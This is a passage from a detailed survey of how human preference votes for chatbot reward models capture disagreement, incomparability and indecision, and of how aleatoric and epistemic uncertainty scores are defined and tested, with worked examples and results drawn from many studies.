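responses per comparison, where c is 32 for repeat pairs, 128 for single votes and 2 for votes with a "cannot choose" option. For one comparison, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 15,300 repeat pairs, 61,300 single votes and 960 votes with the extra option. Covering 10,000 comparisons at once, roughly the size of MultiPref, would take about 45,000 repeat pairs for each of them.

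No developer will collect that much data, but the numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, because they come from a general inequality that allows for the worst case. A normal approximation suggests that about 400 repeat pairs would usually be enough for one comparison with an even vote and a margin of 0.1. That is still about a hundred times the number of raters who judged each MultiPref comparison. With 64 repeat pairs, the most in the simulation, a comparison with an even vote and a true τ of 0.02 would wrongly appear to exceed the 0.15 threshold about one time in six.

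Having very few votes also biases the estimate. The simplest method squares the observed average vote, and random variation tends to make that square too large. With four single votes from an evenly divided population, this method underestimates τ by 0.25 on average. Saravanan and colleagues give a corrected version that removes the bias but not the random error.

Estimating an average over a whole dataset takes far fewer ratings, because the disagreement formula also holds for averages. A developer could take 1,000 comparisons, ask two different raters about each, and ask a third rater about each one twice. If the two raters disagreed on 40% of comparisons and the third rater changed their answer on 10%, average persistent disagreement would be 0.6, give or take about 0.07. This would show how much of the dataset's disagreement is stable, but not which comparisons it comes from. Saravanan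 and colleagues have a similar design in mind, with ordinary votes for most of the data and repeats on a smaller subset.

### Stable differences that are not differences in values

Persistent disagreement includes every stable difference between raters, and Saravanan and colleagues say that some of these may have nothing to do with values. Raters may apply different standards or interpret the task differently. For example, two raters who always interpret the PostgreSQL prompt differently would disagree with each other, even though each would answer consistently.

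The same is true of stable mistakes. A rater who doesn't know that the Sieve of Eratosthenes is the wrong algorithm will probably miss the error the second time too. If 40% of raters make this mistake, τ is high, and following the rule means personalising a wrong answer. Repeats can identify hurried clicks and passing moods as noise, but separating ignorance from values requires other evidence, such as the raters' reasons or an expert's check.

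The second limitation is the assumption that a rater's two votes are independent once their leaning is fixed, which fails if raters remember their first answer. If everyone wavers, but half the raters repeat their first answer to seem consistent, the rate of changed answers falls from 50% to 25%. The formula then gives a τ of 0.5, although the true value is 0. A long gap between the two votes reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, which biases the estimate in the other direction.

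### Choosing among three answers

A developer who knows that a disagreement is persistent may also want to know which preferences go together, to train a chatbot for each group. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies whether this is possible without knowing who belongs to which group. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same difficulty with mixed populations, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that it too ranks answers by Borda count.

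Chidambaram and colleagues assume that a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and formality, and that people differ only in their weights. The aim is to recover how the weights are distributed in the population. If each person judges only one pair of answers, this can be impossible even with infinitely many people. For example, when half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite set, every pair splits evenly, whatever the weights are. This counterexample doesn't rule out recovering other distributions from single pairs.

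A choice among three answers exposes the difference. Take a long, a medium and a short answer. In one population nobody cares about length. In the other, half the people score the three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. Under the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to several options, the first choices are as follows:

| Population | Every pair | Long | Medium | Short |
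|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about length | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two opposed groups | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

People with opposite tastes rarely choose the middle answer. If their preferences were twice as strong, they would choose it only about 2% of the time, so the three-way question also measures how strong the preferences are.

The general result is a 2012 theorem by Fox, Kim and colleagues about models of consumer choice, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to chatbots. It shows that one choice per person from three or more options is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, if there are infinitely many people and some further conditions hold. The answers must vary enough on every feature, extreme weights must be rare enough, and the answers people see must not depend on their preferences. The last condition fails if, for example, raters write their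 own prompts and people with different tastes ask about different things.

The alternative is to ask each person about many sufficiently different pairs. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model may have thousands of features.

To find the groups, Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a chatbot, one for each assumed group. They estimate how likely each rater is to belong to each group from how well that group's copy predicts the rater's choices. They then retrain every copy on all the choices, giving more weight to those from raters who are more likely to belong to its group, and repeat the two steps.

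They tested this on simulated raters who chose phrases that suited their personality. There were three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each rater made one choice. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy for each personality on new pairs, where guessing scores 50%:

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
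| Groups found from pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Groups found from three-way choices | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Groups known in advance, with more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices helped the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but the results were still much closer to guessing than to the results with known groups. Some of the gain may also come from the extra information in each answer, since picking one option out of three shows that it is preferred to both of the others. The theorem shows that enough three-way data would identify the groups, but the experiment suggests that this may take a lot of data.

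### Disagreement that pairwise totals miss

Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any formula for how people choose. They compare two populations that rank options a, b and c. In the first, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. People split evenly on every pair of options in both populations, but in the second nobody ranks b first or last.

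Measures of disagreement therefore differ in how much they can detect. The agreement index, which averages how lopsided the pairwise votes are, is 0 for both populations. Rank variance, which measures how much an option's position varies from person to person, tells them apart. For option a it is

sum over b of p(a,b) × (1 − p(a,b)) + sum over b and c of [p(a,b,c) − p(a,b) × p(a,c)]

where p(a,b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and p(a,b,c) is the share who rank a first among the three. The second sum counts every ordered pair of other options, so with three options it has two terms. In the first population, a has a rank variance of 0.5 + 2 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 0.67. In the second, it is 0.5 + 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1 for a, and 0.5 + 2 × (0 − 1/4) = 0 for b.

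Pairwise totals thus determine an option's average rank, which its Borda count reflects, but not the variance of its rank. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that pairwise totals don't determine divisiveness either, which compares an option's average standing among people who prefer it to some other option with its standing among those who don't. Calculating either variance or divisiveness requires people's first choices from sets of three options.

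This limits what a distributional reward model can learn from pairs. A mean-and-variance model can estimate relative spreads from them only because it assumes values follow bell curves.

Sets of three are not always enough either. For any set size, Ouaguenouni and colleagues construct two populations that make the same first choices from all sets up to that size but different ones from some larger set. Pairs are enough under certain assumptions, for example if everyone has an ideal point on a common scale, such as a favourite length, and likes answers less the further they are from it. Anyone who prefers the long answer to the medium one must then like the short one least. If half the people prefer long to medium and the other half prefer short to medium, nobody ranks medium first, so the pairwise votes reveal the two camps.

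Without assumptions of this kind, even knowing people's first choices from every possible set may not reveal the groups. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) proves that some sets of rankings can't be recovered uniquely from such choices. For example, a population split evenly between the rankings a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c makes the same first choices from every set as one split evenly between a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d. A developer would know that people disagree about a and b and about c and d, but not whether those who prefer a to b also prefer c to d. Full rankings, or several choices from each person, would show this.

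### What public datasets record

Most existing data come from the least informative format. Xu and colleagues point out that major public preference datasets have either a single rater per item or one combined label. The distinctions above require more detailed records. Several votes per item give an estimate of how people divide, and rater IDs link each person's choices across items so that researchers can look for groups. Repeated items measure persistent disagreement, a tie or "cannot choose" option measures the non-binary share, and written reasons help separate errors and misreadings from differences in what people want.

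The table covers four datasets about chatbots and two about whether one sentence follows from another. A dash marks a feature to confirm in the dataset's documentation.

| Dataset | Raters per item | Rater identity or background | Repeats | Ties or abstention | Reasons | Distinction it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | – | – | Ties | – | Shared indifference from opposed preferences |
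| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 | – | – | Equal ratings possible | – | Shared indifference from opposed preferences |
| PRISM | – | Background, including age, education and religion | – | – | – | Differences between groups from differences within them |
| DICES | – | Demographic background | – | – | – | Differences between groups from differences within them |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | – | – | – | – | An evenly divided population from a chance split |
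| VARIERR NLI | 4 | – | Raters review their own reasons | Several labels allowed | Yes | Errors that raters admit from differences that remain |

DICES contains judgements of whether chatbot conversations are safe, and its creators deliberately recruited a wide range of raters. The same questions apply to other candidates, such as HelpSteer3, PersonalLLM and Measuring Hate Speech.

The second round in VARIERR NLI comes closest to a repeat, but it can't be used in the formula for τ because raters reviewed their earlier reasons instead of labelling the items again. A developer who wants to measure persistent disagreement in chatbot preferences may therefore have to collect repeat labels.

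Raters can use the tie option in MultiPref both when they find two answers equally good and when they find them too different to compare. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single button for both cases gives only their combined share, and that measuring each share requires separate buttons.

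## The view that some options cannot be ranked, even by one person

A rater who cannot choose between the two necklace answers may find them equally good (indifference), may find them incomparable, or may prefer one without having worked out which. If the rater is indifferent, slightly improving one answer should make them prefer it. If they have a preference they haven't worked out, more time to think or more information should help them find it. If they find the answers incomparable, they may still be unable to choose after any of these changes.

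If some options really are incomparable, votes can split evenly even among careful, well-informed people who share the same values. A split can also persist because raters never work out what they prefer. In that case, the uncertainty is aleatoric for the model, even though it comes from raters not knowing their own preferences.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz discusses a person who could have a career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose Ann has thought about both for months and finds neither better. The argument that the two careers are not equally good takes four steps:

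1. A legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the same career without it.
2. If law and music were exactly equal, the better-paid legal career would therefore be better than music.
3. Ann does not find the better-paid legal career better than music.
4. So law and music were not equal for her, although neither was better.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz treats this pattern as the mark of what he calls incommensurability. In his view, reason cannot determine the options' relative value, which is different from the options being nearly equal. Both are reasonable choices, and the person chooses between them by an act of will. Raz adds that some relationships depend on refusing to compare, and that someone who would name a price for a friend's company doesn't fully understand friendship.

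Ruth Chang accepts that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but denies that they are incomparable. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A very bad artist is clearly less creative than Mozart, so those two are comparable. She then imagines a series of artists that runs from the bad one to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. If one small step can't make an artist incomparable with Mozart, then Michelangelo is comparable with him too. Critics reply that similar reasoning would prove that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap of sand.

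John Broome's "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997) challenges the third step. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, because nothing fixes exactly how much salary makes up for a given amount of music. The claim that the better-paid legal career is better would then be neither true nor false, but the argument works only if the claim is false.

Others, such as Donald Regan, hold that one career is better or the two are equal, and that Ann doesn't know which. Suppose her best estimate is that the careers are equal, with a standard deviation of 10 points on the difference. A raise worth 1 point increases the chance that law is better from 50% to only 54%, which would explain why she still hesitates. But the raise also makes law 1 point better in expectation, so if she had to choose, she should take law, however unsure she is. She would not have this reason to choose law if the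 careers were incomparable.

The argument gives good reason not to treat every hard choice as a tie, but less reason to accept any particular account of what hard choices are. Forced votes can't show which account is correct either.

### Several utility functions for one person

Economists usually describe a person's preferences with one utility function, which gives every option a number and so ranks every pair. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, trace the alternative to Robert Aumann, whose 1962 theory of utility does not assume that a person can rank every pair. Later economists developed a version in which a person has several utility functions and prefers one option to another only when all of them agree.

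Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give an example with two utility functions, which includes these three options:

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9.47 | 3.05 |
| Q | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| R | 7.25 | 1.79 |

The person prefers P to R, because P is higher on both utilities. P and Q are incomparable, because P is higher on the first utility and Q is higher on the second. This reproduces the small-improvement pattern, because adding 0.1 to both of P's utilities makes it better than the original P but still not better than Q.

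The strict unanimity rule is also demanding, because even a tiny loss on one value blocks a preference, however large the gain on the other. In the example, Q is far ahead on the second utility and only 0.37 behind on the first. Many people would call Q better overall, but the rule does not allow a preference for it.

The same mathematics fits the rival accounts of Ann's choice. Her utility functions could represent values she holds at once, acceptable ways of making "better" precise, or guesses about one true ranking.

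Benavoli and colleagues distinguish incomparability from a limited ability to notice differences. Someone with a single utility function may be unable to tell two options apart when the difference in utility is below some threshold, but a noticeable improvement to either option would produce a preference. Someone with two conflicting utilities may be unable to rank two options even when the differences between them are obvious.

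### How a forced choice comes to look like error

Suppose a rater values information and brevity. The long necklace answer scores 8 for information and 3 for brevity, and the short one scores 3 and 8. The rater can't rank them, but the format requires a choice. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the rater then combines the two values with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If A leads B by d₁ on the first value and d₂ on the second, the chance of choosing A is approximately

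Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (v·|d₁ − d₂|) )

where t is the average weight on the first value and v is the standard deviation of that weight.

For the long answer, d₁ is 5 and d₂ is −5. If information has an average weight of 0.6 and v is 0.11, the rater chooses the long answer 82% of the time. If asked twice, the rater would choose differently about 30% of the time. None of these choices is a mistake, because the rater's two values stay fixed while the balance between them shifts. An observer who assumes a single utility function would wrongly conclude that the rater prefers the long answer and sometimes makes mistakes.

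The formula could help detect this. In another pair, one answer might lead by 1 point on both values. Its weighted lead would be 1, the same as the long answer's, but there would be no trade-off, so the rater would choose it every time. Ordinary random error would be the same for both pairs, so if the rater changes their choice more often on pairs with a trade-off, after allowing for the size of the lead, that would be a sign of conflicting values.

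Benavoli and colleagues apply this to an AI assistant that tries to do what a person wants and can either act or defer to them. They prove that if the assistant is certain of the person's utilities and sees the person as prone to error, deferring is never its best option. Forcing a rational person to choose between options they can't rank can make them look error-prone. In their model, letting the person say they can't rank the options removes this problem.

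### Conflict and indifference

A less strict model comes from Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They describe a person as having several priorities, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a given comparison, the model adds up the evidence for each side separately:

evidence for A = sum, over the priorities that favour A, of weight × how strongly the priority favours A

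It does the same for B. If the total evidence is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is high enough but the difference is a small fraction of it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person has a preference. With both thresholds at 0.25, three invented comparisons come out as follows:

| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | Difference ÷ total | State | Bradley-Terry chance of choosing A |
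|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | Indifference | 62% |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.06 | Conflict | 62% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Prefers A | 95% |

The last column uses the noise level from Flanigan and Si's simulations. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference in evidence, which is 0.05 in both of the first two rows, so its prediction is the same for a choice that hardly matters and an agonising one. Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley. Few people care whether it hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but a choice between one's mother and 1,000 strangers may be impossible to settle.

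They prove that Bradley-Terry and similar score-based models are a special case of theirs, with both thresholds at zero and priorities that can be applied to each case on its own. Their model also doesn't require unanimity. With equal weights, the evidence in the earlier table favors Q over P so strongly that Q wins at any conflict threshold below 0.88, provided the comparison matters enough to rule out indifference.

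There is some evidence that people experience such states. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices between kidney patients. They looked for signs such as hedging, going back and forth, or saying the choice was hard. Eighteen people showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs on at least two of the three choices. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Hesitation doesn't prove incomparability, though, since people also hesitate when they are unsure of their own preferences.

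### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si simulated people who compared candidates described by five features, with 40 random sets of weights on the features. The learner assumed the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated people followed it when they had a preference, but settled undecided cases in one of three other ways. The table shows how much worse the learned choices were, as a share of the available range of utility:

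| How the person settles undecided cases | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that gives an answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so forced comparisons may be good enough for routine decisions. But the worst cases are serious, and the learned weights were also wrong by 14–24% of the largest possible error. When people defaulted to their most important priority, the learner overestimated that priority's weight in 38 of 40 runs. A developer who read the weights as a description of the person's values would therefore think the person was more single-minded than they are.

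Letting people say they were undecided made the learned weights much more accurate. With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner needed about 25 comparisons to bring the total error in the weights (at most 2) below 0.05. After 100 comparisons the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices that followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Discarding the undecided cases gave the largest error, 0.34.

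A report of indecision is informative because it bounds the weights from above and below. "I prefer A" shows only that the evidence for A is greater, while "I can't decide" shows that the two sides are close or that neither has much weight. Offering separate buttons for conflict and indifference barely changed the speed of learning.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that these gains depend on simulated people who report their state accurately, apart from some noise, and never press the button just to save effort. The learner also selected the most informative comparisons, and a fixed set of prompts might give smaller gains. When indecision was very common, ideal forced choices sometimes did better.

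### Priorities that single comparisons miss

Some priorities, such as equality, concern the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose someone must allocate two identical goods between Ben, a relative, and Carla, a stranger. This person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. The best plan is to give them one good each, so whether equality favours giving the first good to Ben or Carla depends on who gets the second. If the person doesn't know who that will be, they can't use equality to choose, so they give the first good to Ben because he is family.

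The same happens with the second good. A learner that takes each answer at face value gives both goods to Ben. This person values that plan at 0.10, and would value a plan with one good each at 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can reveal the weight on equality in a case like this, even if the learner knows that the person might care about it. A "cannot decide" button would not solve the problem. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words and then using comparisons to estimate the weights.

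### Adding ties and incomparability to the formula

One of the extensions that Chen and colleagues used for training on ties is Roger Davidson's model from 1970. For a score difference d, it gives

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

where ν measures how readily the person calls a tie. With ν = 1, the chance of a tie is 33% when the scores are equal and 18% when they differ by 3 points. The model treats a tie as a sign that two scores are close, which suits indifference but not conflict.

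Drago and colleagues add a fourth answer, "incomparable", and give each option a separate utility for each objective, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. The chance of preferring A rises with the sum of A's leads over B, and the chance of "incomparable" rises with how far apart those leads are. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's, and without ties as well, to Bradley-Terry. For two objectives and one choice of settings, it gives:

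| A's lead on each objective | A better | B better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4 and −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| 4 and 4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |

Forced votes would split evenly in both of the first two rows, but the four-answer format separates them clearly.

Drago and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of such answers, over a sufficiently varied set of comparisons, recovers the total utility of each option, up to a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. With two objectives, the answers also reveal the individual utilities, but not which objective is which or how large the conflicts are. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities can fit equally well, because the answers depend only on the sum and the spread of the leads. For example, leads of 2, −1 and −1 have the same sum and spread as leads of about 1.73,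 −1.73 and 0, although A trails on two objectives in the first case and only one in the second.

So a developer could learn which answer is better overall and how much conflict a comparison involves, but not necessarily which values conflict. The developer must also decide in advance how many objectives there are. Training is harder than for Bradley-Terry, because with any model that handles all four answers sensibly, the training procedure can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. Drago and colleagues describe a way around this for two objectives.

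### What people do when they can decline

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested whether undecided people behave as if they were choosing at random. Participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to choose a patient, and 62 could choose a patient or flip a coin.

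| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Coin flip allowed | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

The popular patient got 83% of the votes when choices were forced. In the second group, the share is 77% if each coin flip counts as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if coin flips are left out. McElfresh and colleagues tested whether either way of counting made the two groups match, and rejected both. Their test treated each person's 15 answers as independent observations, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

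The figures also suggest that, if the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin gave about 71% of their votes to the popular patient when they had to choose. This counts against the assumption in Saravanan and colleagues' model that people with no preference are equally likely to pick either option. However, some of the coin flippers may have had a weak preference that they were glad not to act on.

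People decline to choose for several reasons, and only some involve incomparability. McElfresh and colleagues list cases when the options are too similar, when both are unattractive or both are very attractive, and when each has advantages over the other. In moral cases, people may also want someone else to take responsibility.

A 1992 experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir suggests that trade-offs do matter. They asked people to imagine a one-day sale of CD players. When the shop offered only a cheap, popular model, 34% chose to wait and learn more, compared with 46% when it also offered a better, more expensive model at a good price. An extra option should not make buying less attractive to someone with a complete ranking, though it might make people wait because they realise how little they know about CD players.

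### Changing an answer on purpose

Researchers usually take a changed answer as a sign of error or a shift in preference. Economists have also tested whether people sometimes want to give different answers. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), participants answered some questions again after a gap and others several times in a row. The researchers told them in advance about the repeats in a row.

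*Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, a later overview (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), reports that 71% of participants changed their answers when questions were repeated in a row. Forgetting or a change of mood can hardly explain this, since they had just answered the same question. These participants also tended to change their answers after a gap. Nearly all the changes came on hard questions, where neither option was clearly better. That detail alone doesn't rule out error, since the Bradley-Terry model also predicts more changes when scores are close, so the announced repeats are stronger evidence against error.

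In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva kept one option fixed and varied the value of the other from question to question, and participants could randomise each time. Most did so on most of the questions, over a wide range of values. This resembles the small-improvement pattern, because making one option somewhat better often failed to settle the choice. But a person with a complete ranking might also randomise to spread risk or avoid regret.

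Adeney's experiment in *Motivating Mixtures* gives reason for caution about using incomparability to explain why people mix options. Of the three reasons it was designed to separate, random variation in choice accounted for most of the mixing, while incomplete preferences and a taste for spreading risk each explained only a small part. People may therefore change their answers on purpose without finding the options incomparable.

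Much of this research uses gambles, where mixing options can help by spreading risk. A rater who compares two chatbot answers has no such risk to spread. However, the overview by Agranov and Ortoleva reports a desire to randomise in choices about sharing with others and about waiting for rewards as well.

When raters deliberately change their answers, the estimate of persistent disagreement, τ, can be too low. Suppose 60% of raters are firm and split evenly between A and B, while the other 40% choose one answer the first time and the other the second time, in random order. Two different raters disagree 50% of the time, and a single rater changes their answer 40% of the time, so the formula gives a τ of 2 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.2, but the true value is 0.6. The error arises because raters who deliberately alternate don't give two independent answers. A coin-flip option might reduce the problem,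 because raters who want to mix could choose it both times.

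## Do separate scores for the two kinds measure different things?

A developer might collect more votes where an epistemic score is high and preserve disagreement where an aleatoric score is high. This approach relies on the two scores measuring different things. Sceptics doubt that the two quantities are well defined, and tests have found that the scores often rise and fall together.

### The line moves with what a model can observe

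As the necklace vote showed, a split that looks irreducible from the text alone can become mostly predictable once a model has each rater's past choices. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends on what information the developer gives the model.

Chatbots make the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate because they can ask questions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-Language Model Agents* that a chatbot can reduce its uncertainty about what a user wants by asking, but that this uncertainty becomes irreducible once it stops asking. They take the argument from the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the two labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

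Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even when the available information is fixed. Suppose a model has narrowed the possibilities to everyone preferring answer A or everyone preferring answer B. The entropy calculation puts its epistemic uncertainty at 1 bit, the maximum. But some researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many hypotheses remain plausible, which makes it close to zero here. Others define it by distance from the training data, which the example doesn't specify.

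Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. In the earlier Borda example, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although B gets only 40% of the votes. Some researchers would call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric because more votes can't remove it for this type of model, while others would call it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it.

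*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers expect the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to cover more concepts than two terms can. It proposes starting from the decision to be made and how bad it would be to get it wrong.

### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

Young proves that the usual two categories are incomplete. For example, suppose a forecaster can collect data only in one town, where every observation is a fair coin toss. In a second town, a hidden switch makes every observation heads or every observation tails. The forecaster has to predict an observation in the second town and thinks both positions of the switch are equally likely. A million tosses from the first town would not help, but a single observation from the second would settle the question.

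Researchers usually measure epistemic uncertainty as mutual information and define it as the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove. In the example, the measure and the definition conflict. Knowing the switch's position would remove all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit and the aleatoric part is zero, but no amount of training data reduces that bit. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data from another source can remove.

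A prompt with two readings can produce this kind of uncertainty in preference data. Suppose half the users who write "Pretend you are a postgresql server" want a description and half want a simulated database, and raters have to guess which. With a thousand more raters, we could measure very precisely how people guess, but we would still have to ask a particular user to find out what they want.

If the developer only wants to predict the next rater's vote, this split is aleatoric. The missing context becomes a separate case when the developer wants to give the user what they asked for. Such missing context is probably common, since Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google queries were ambiguous, such as a question about a film's release date that doesn't name the country.

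An ensemble can miss this uncertainty. If votes on a prompt split evenly, each well-trained reward model learns to predict 50%, so their predictions agree and the epistemic score is close to zero. Young showed this with eight small networks and a noisier version of the two towns, in which observations in the second town match the switch 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout training, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.33 bits early on to 0.0005 bits at the end.

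Ensembles can also err in the other direction. For linear models with more parameters than data points, Young shows that the variance between members depends on the size of their random starting weights. Doubling that size quadruples the variance, even with the same data.

### The case for keeping the division

Defenders can accept that the line between the two kinds can shift, but reply that once a developer has settled which inputs the model gets and what data are available, the developer can still use the division to decide what to collect next. Some critics agree. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labelling random examples or those with high entropy, while adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the terms are useful for choosing training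 data, if researchers define them each time.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose a wider definition. Machine-learning researchers usually attribute epistemic uncertainty to the model's parameters, which more training data would pin down. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would call any uncertainty epistemic if an available "experiment" can reduce it. The experiment could be another label, but also a clarifying question, a document search or a different prompt template. The reducible part is

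entropy before the experiment − average entropy after it

Suppose the two readings of the PostgreSQL prompt are equally common, and users prefer the answer that fits their reading 90% of the time. Before any experiment, the uncertainty about which answer this user prefers is 1 bit. Another rater's vote doesn't reduce it if the developer already knows how raters split. Asking the user which reading they meant reduces it by 0.53 bits. The remaining 0.47 bits are "effectively" aleatoric, meaning none of the available experiments can reduce them.

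This definition would also settle some disputes about names. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues discuss a method by Hou and colleagues that generates possible clarifications of a question and measures how much they reduce the model's uncertainty. Hou and colleagues called this reducible part aleatoric because the ambiguity is in the input, but they also suggested that the model ask the user for clarification.

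Supporters of the proposal acknowledge that it makes extra work for developers, who have to list the possible sources of uncertainty in advance and estimate how users would answer a question before deciding whether to ask it. A language model can simulate the answers, but if they differ from what users would actually say, the estimated value of asking will also be wrong.

Young would say this defence gives up the original division, because "reducible" now depends on a list of experiments. But the two sides mostly agree on the mathematics. Young's practical complaint is about systems that respond to every high epistemic score by collecting more of the same data, which wastes money when the missing information has to come from a different source.

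### How closely the scores move together

The best-known measurements come from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which rebuilt 19 methods for estimating uncertainty and tested most of them on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions for each image, as an ensemble does, so their total entropy can be split into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, which is higher than it should be if they measured different things. On a smaller image dataset, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

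Some correlation was unavoidable. Ambiguous images were rarer in the training data, so the models also had less chance to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounted for a correlation of at most 0.45.

The entropy formula itself probably contributes. Suppose two reward models disagree by 2 points about how far answer A is ahead of answer B:

| Predicted leads for A | Predicted votes for A | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
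|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 27% and 73% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 and 5 | 95% and 99% | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The models' scores are equally far apart in both rows, but the epistemic part is more than ten times larger when the models predict a close vote. Comparisons that look evenly split therefore tend to get high values for both parts.

Separate scores seem possible if they come from different methods. One method in the benchmark measures how far an image lies from the training data. It was the best at detecting corrupted images, and its scores were unrelated to how much people disagreed about an image's label. Their correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. However, the method had trained on the same corruptions that the test used, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were more severe.

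Later work found high correlations in another field. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the correlation reached 0.91 for one method.

The true uncertainties may themselves be correlated, so a high correlation between the scores does not prove failure. Checking this requires data for which the true uncertainties are known. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi (2026), took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known random processes, which allowed them to calculate both uncertainties. They tested 17 methods. The rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

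When Wizgall and colleagues defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of plausible answers, the true values of the two kinds of uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.42. An ordinary ensemble's two scores had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more correlated than the true values. One method based on decision trees had a correlation of 1.00. The researchers conclude that excess correlation is a less severe problem than the 2024 benchmark suggested, at least by this definition. They also found that the methods with the least excess correlation were not necessarily the most accurate. They tested predictions of numbers, whereas a vote between two answers is a choice between categories.

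The training data also matters. On artificial data, Foglia and colleagues found that a model trained on one answer per input gave an "epistemic" estimate that peaked exactly where the noise did. When the model was trained on two answers per input, its epistemic estimate no longer changed with the level of noise. But the predicted noise was not informative far from the training data.

### Tests against human disagreement

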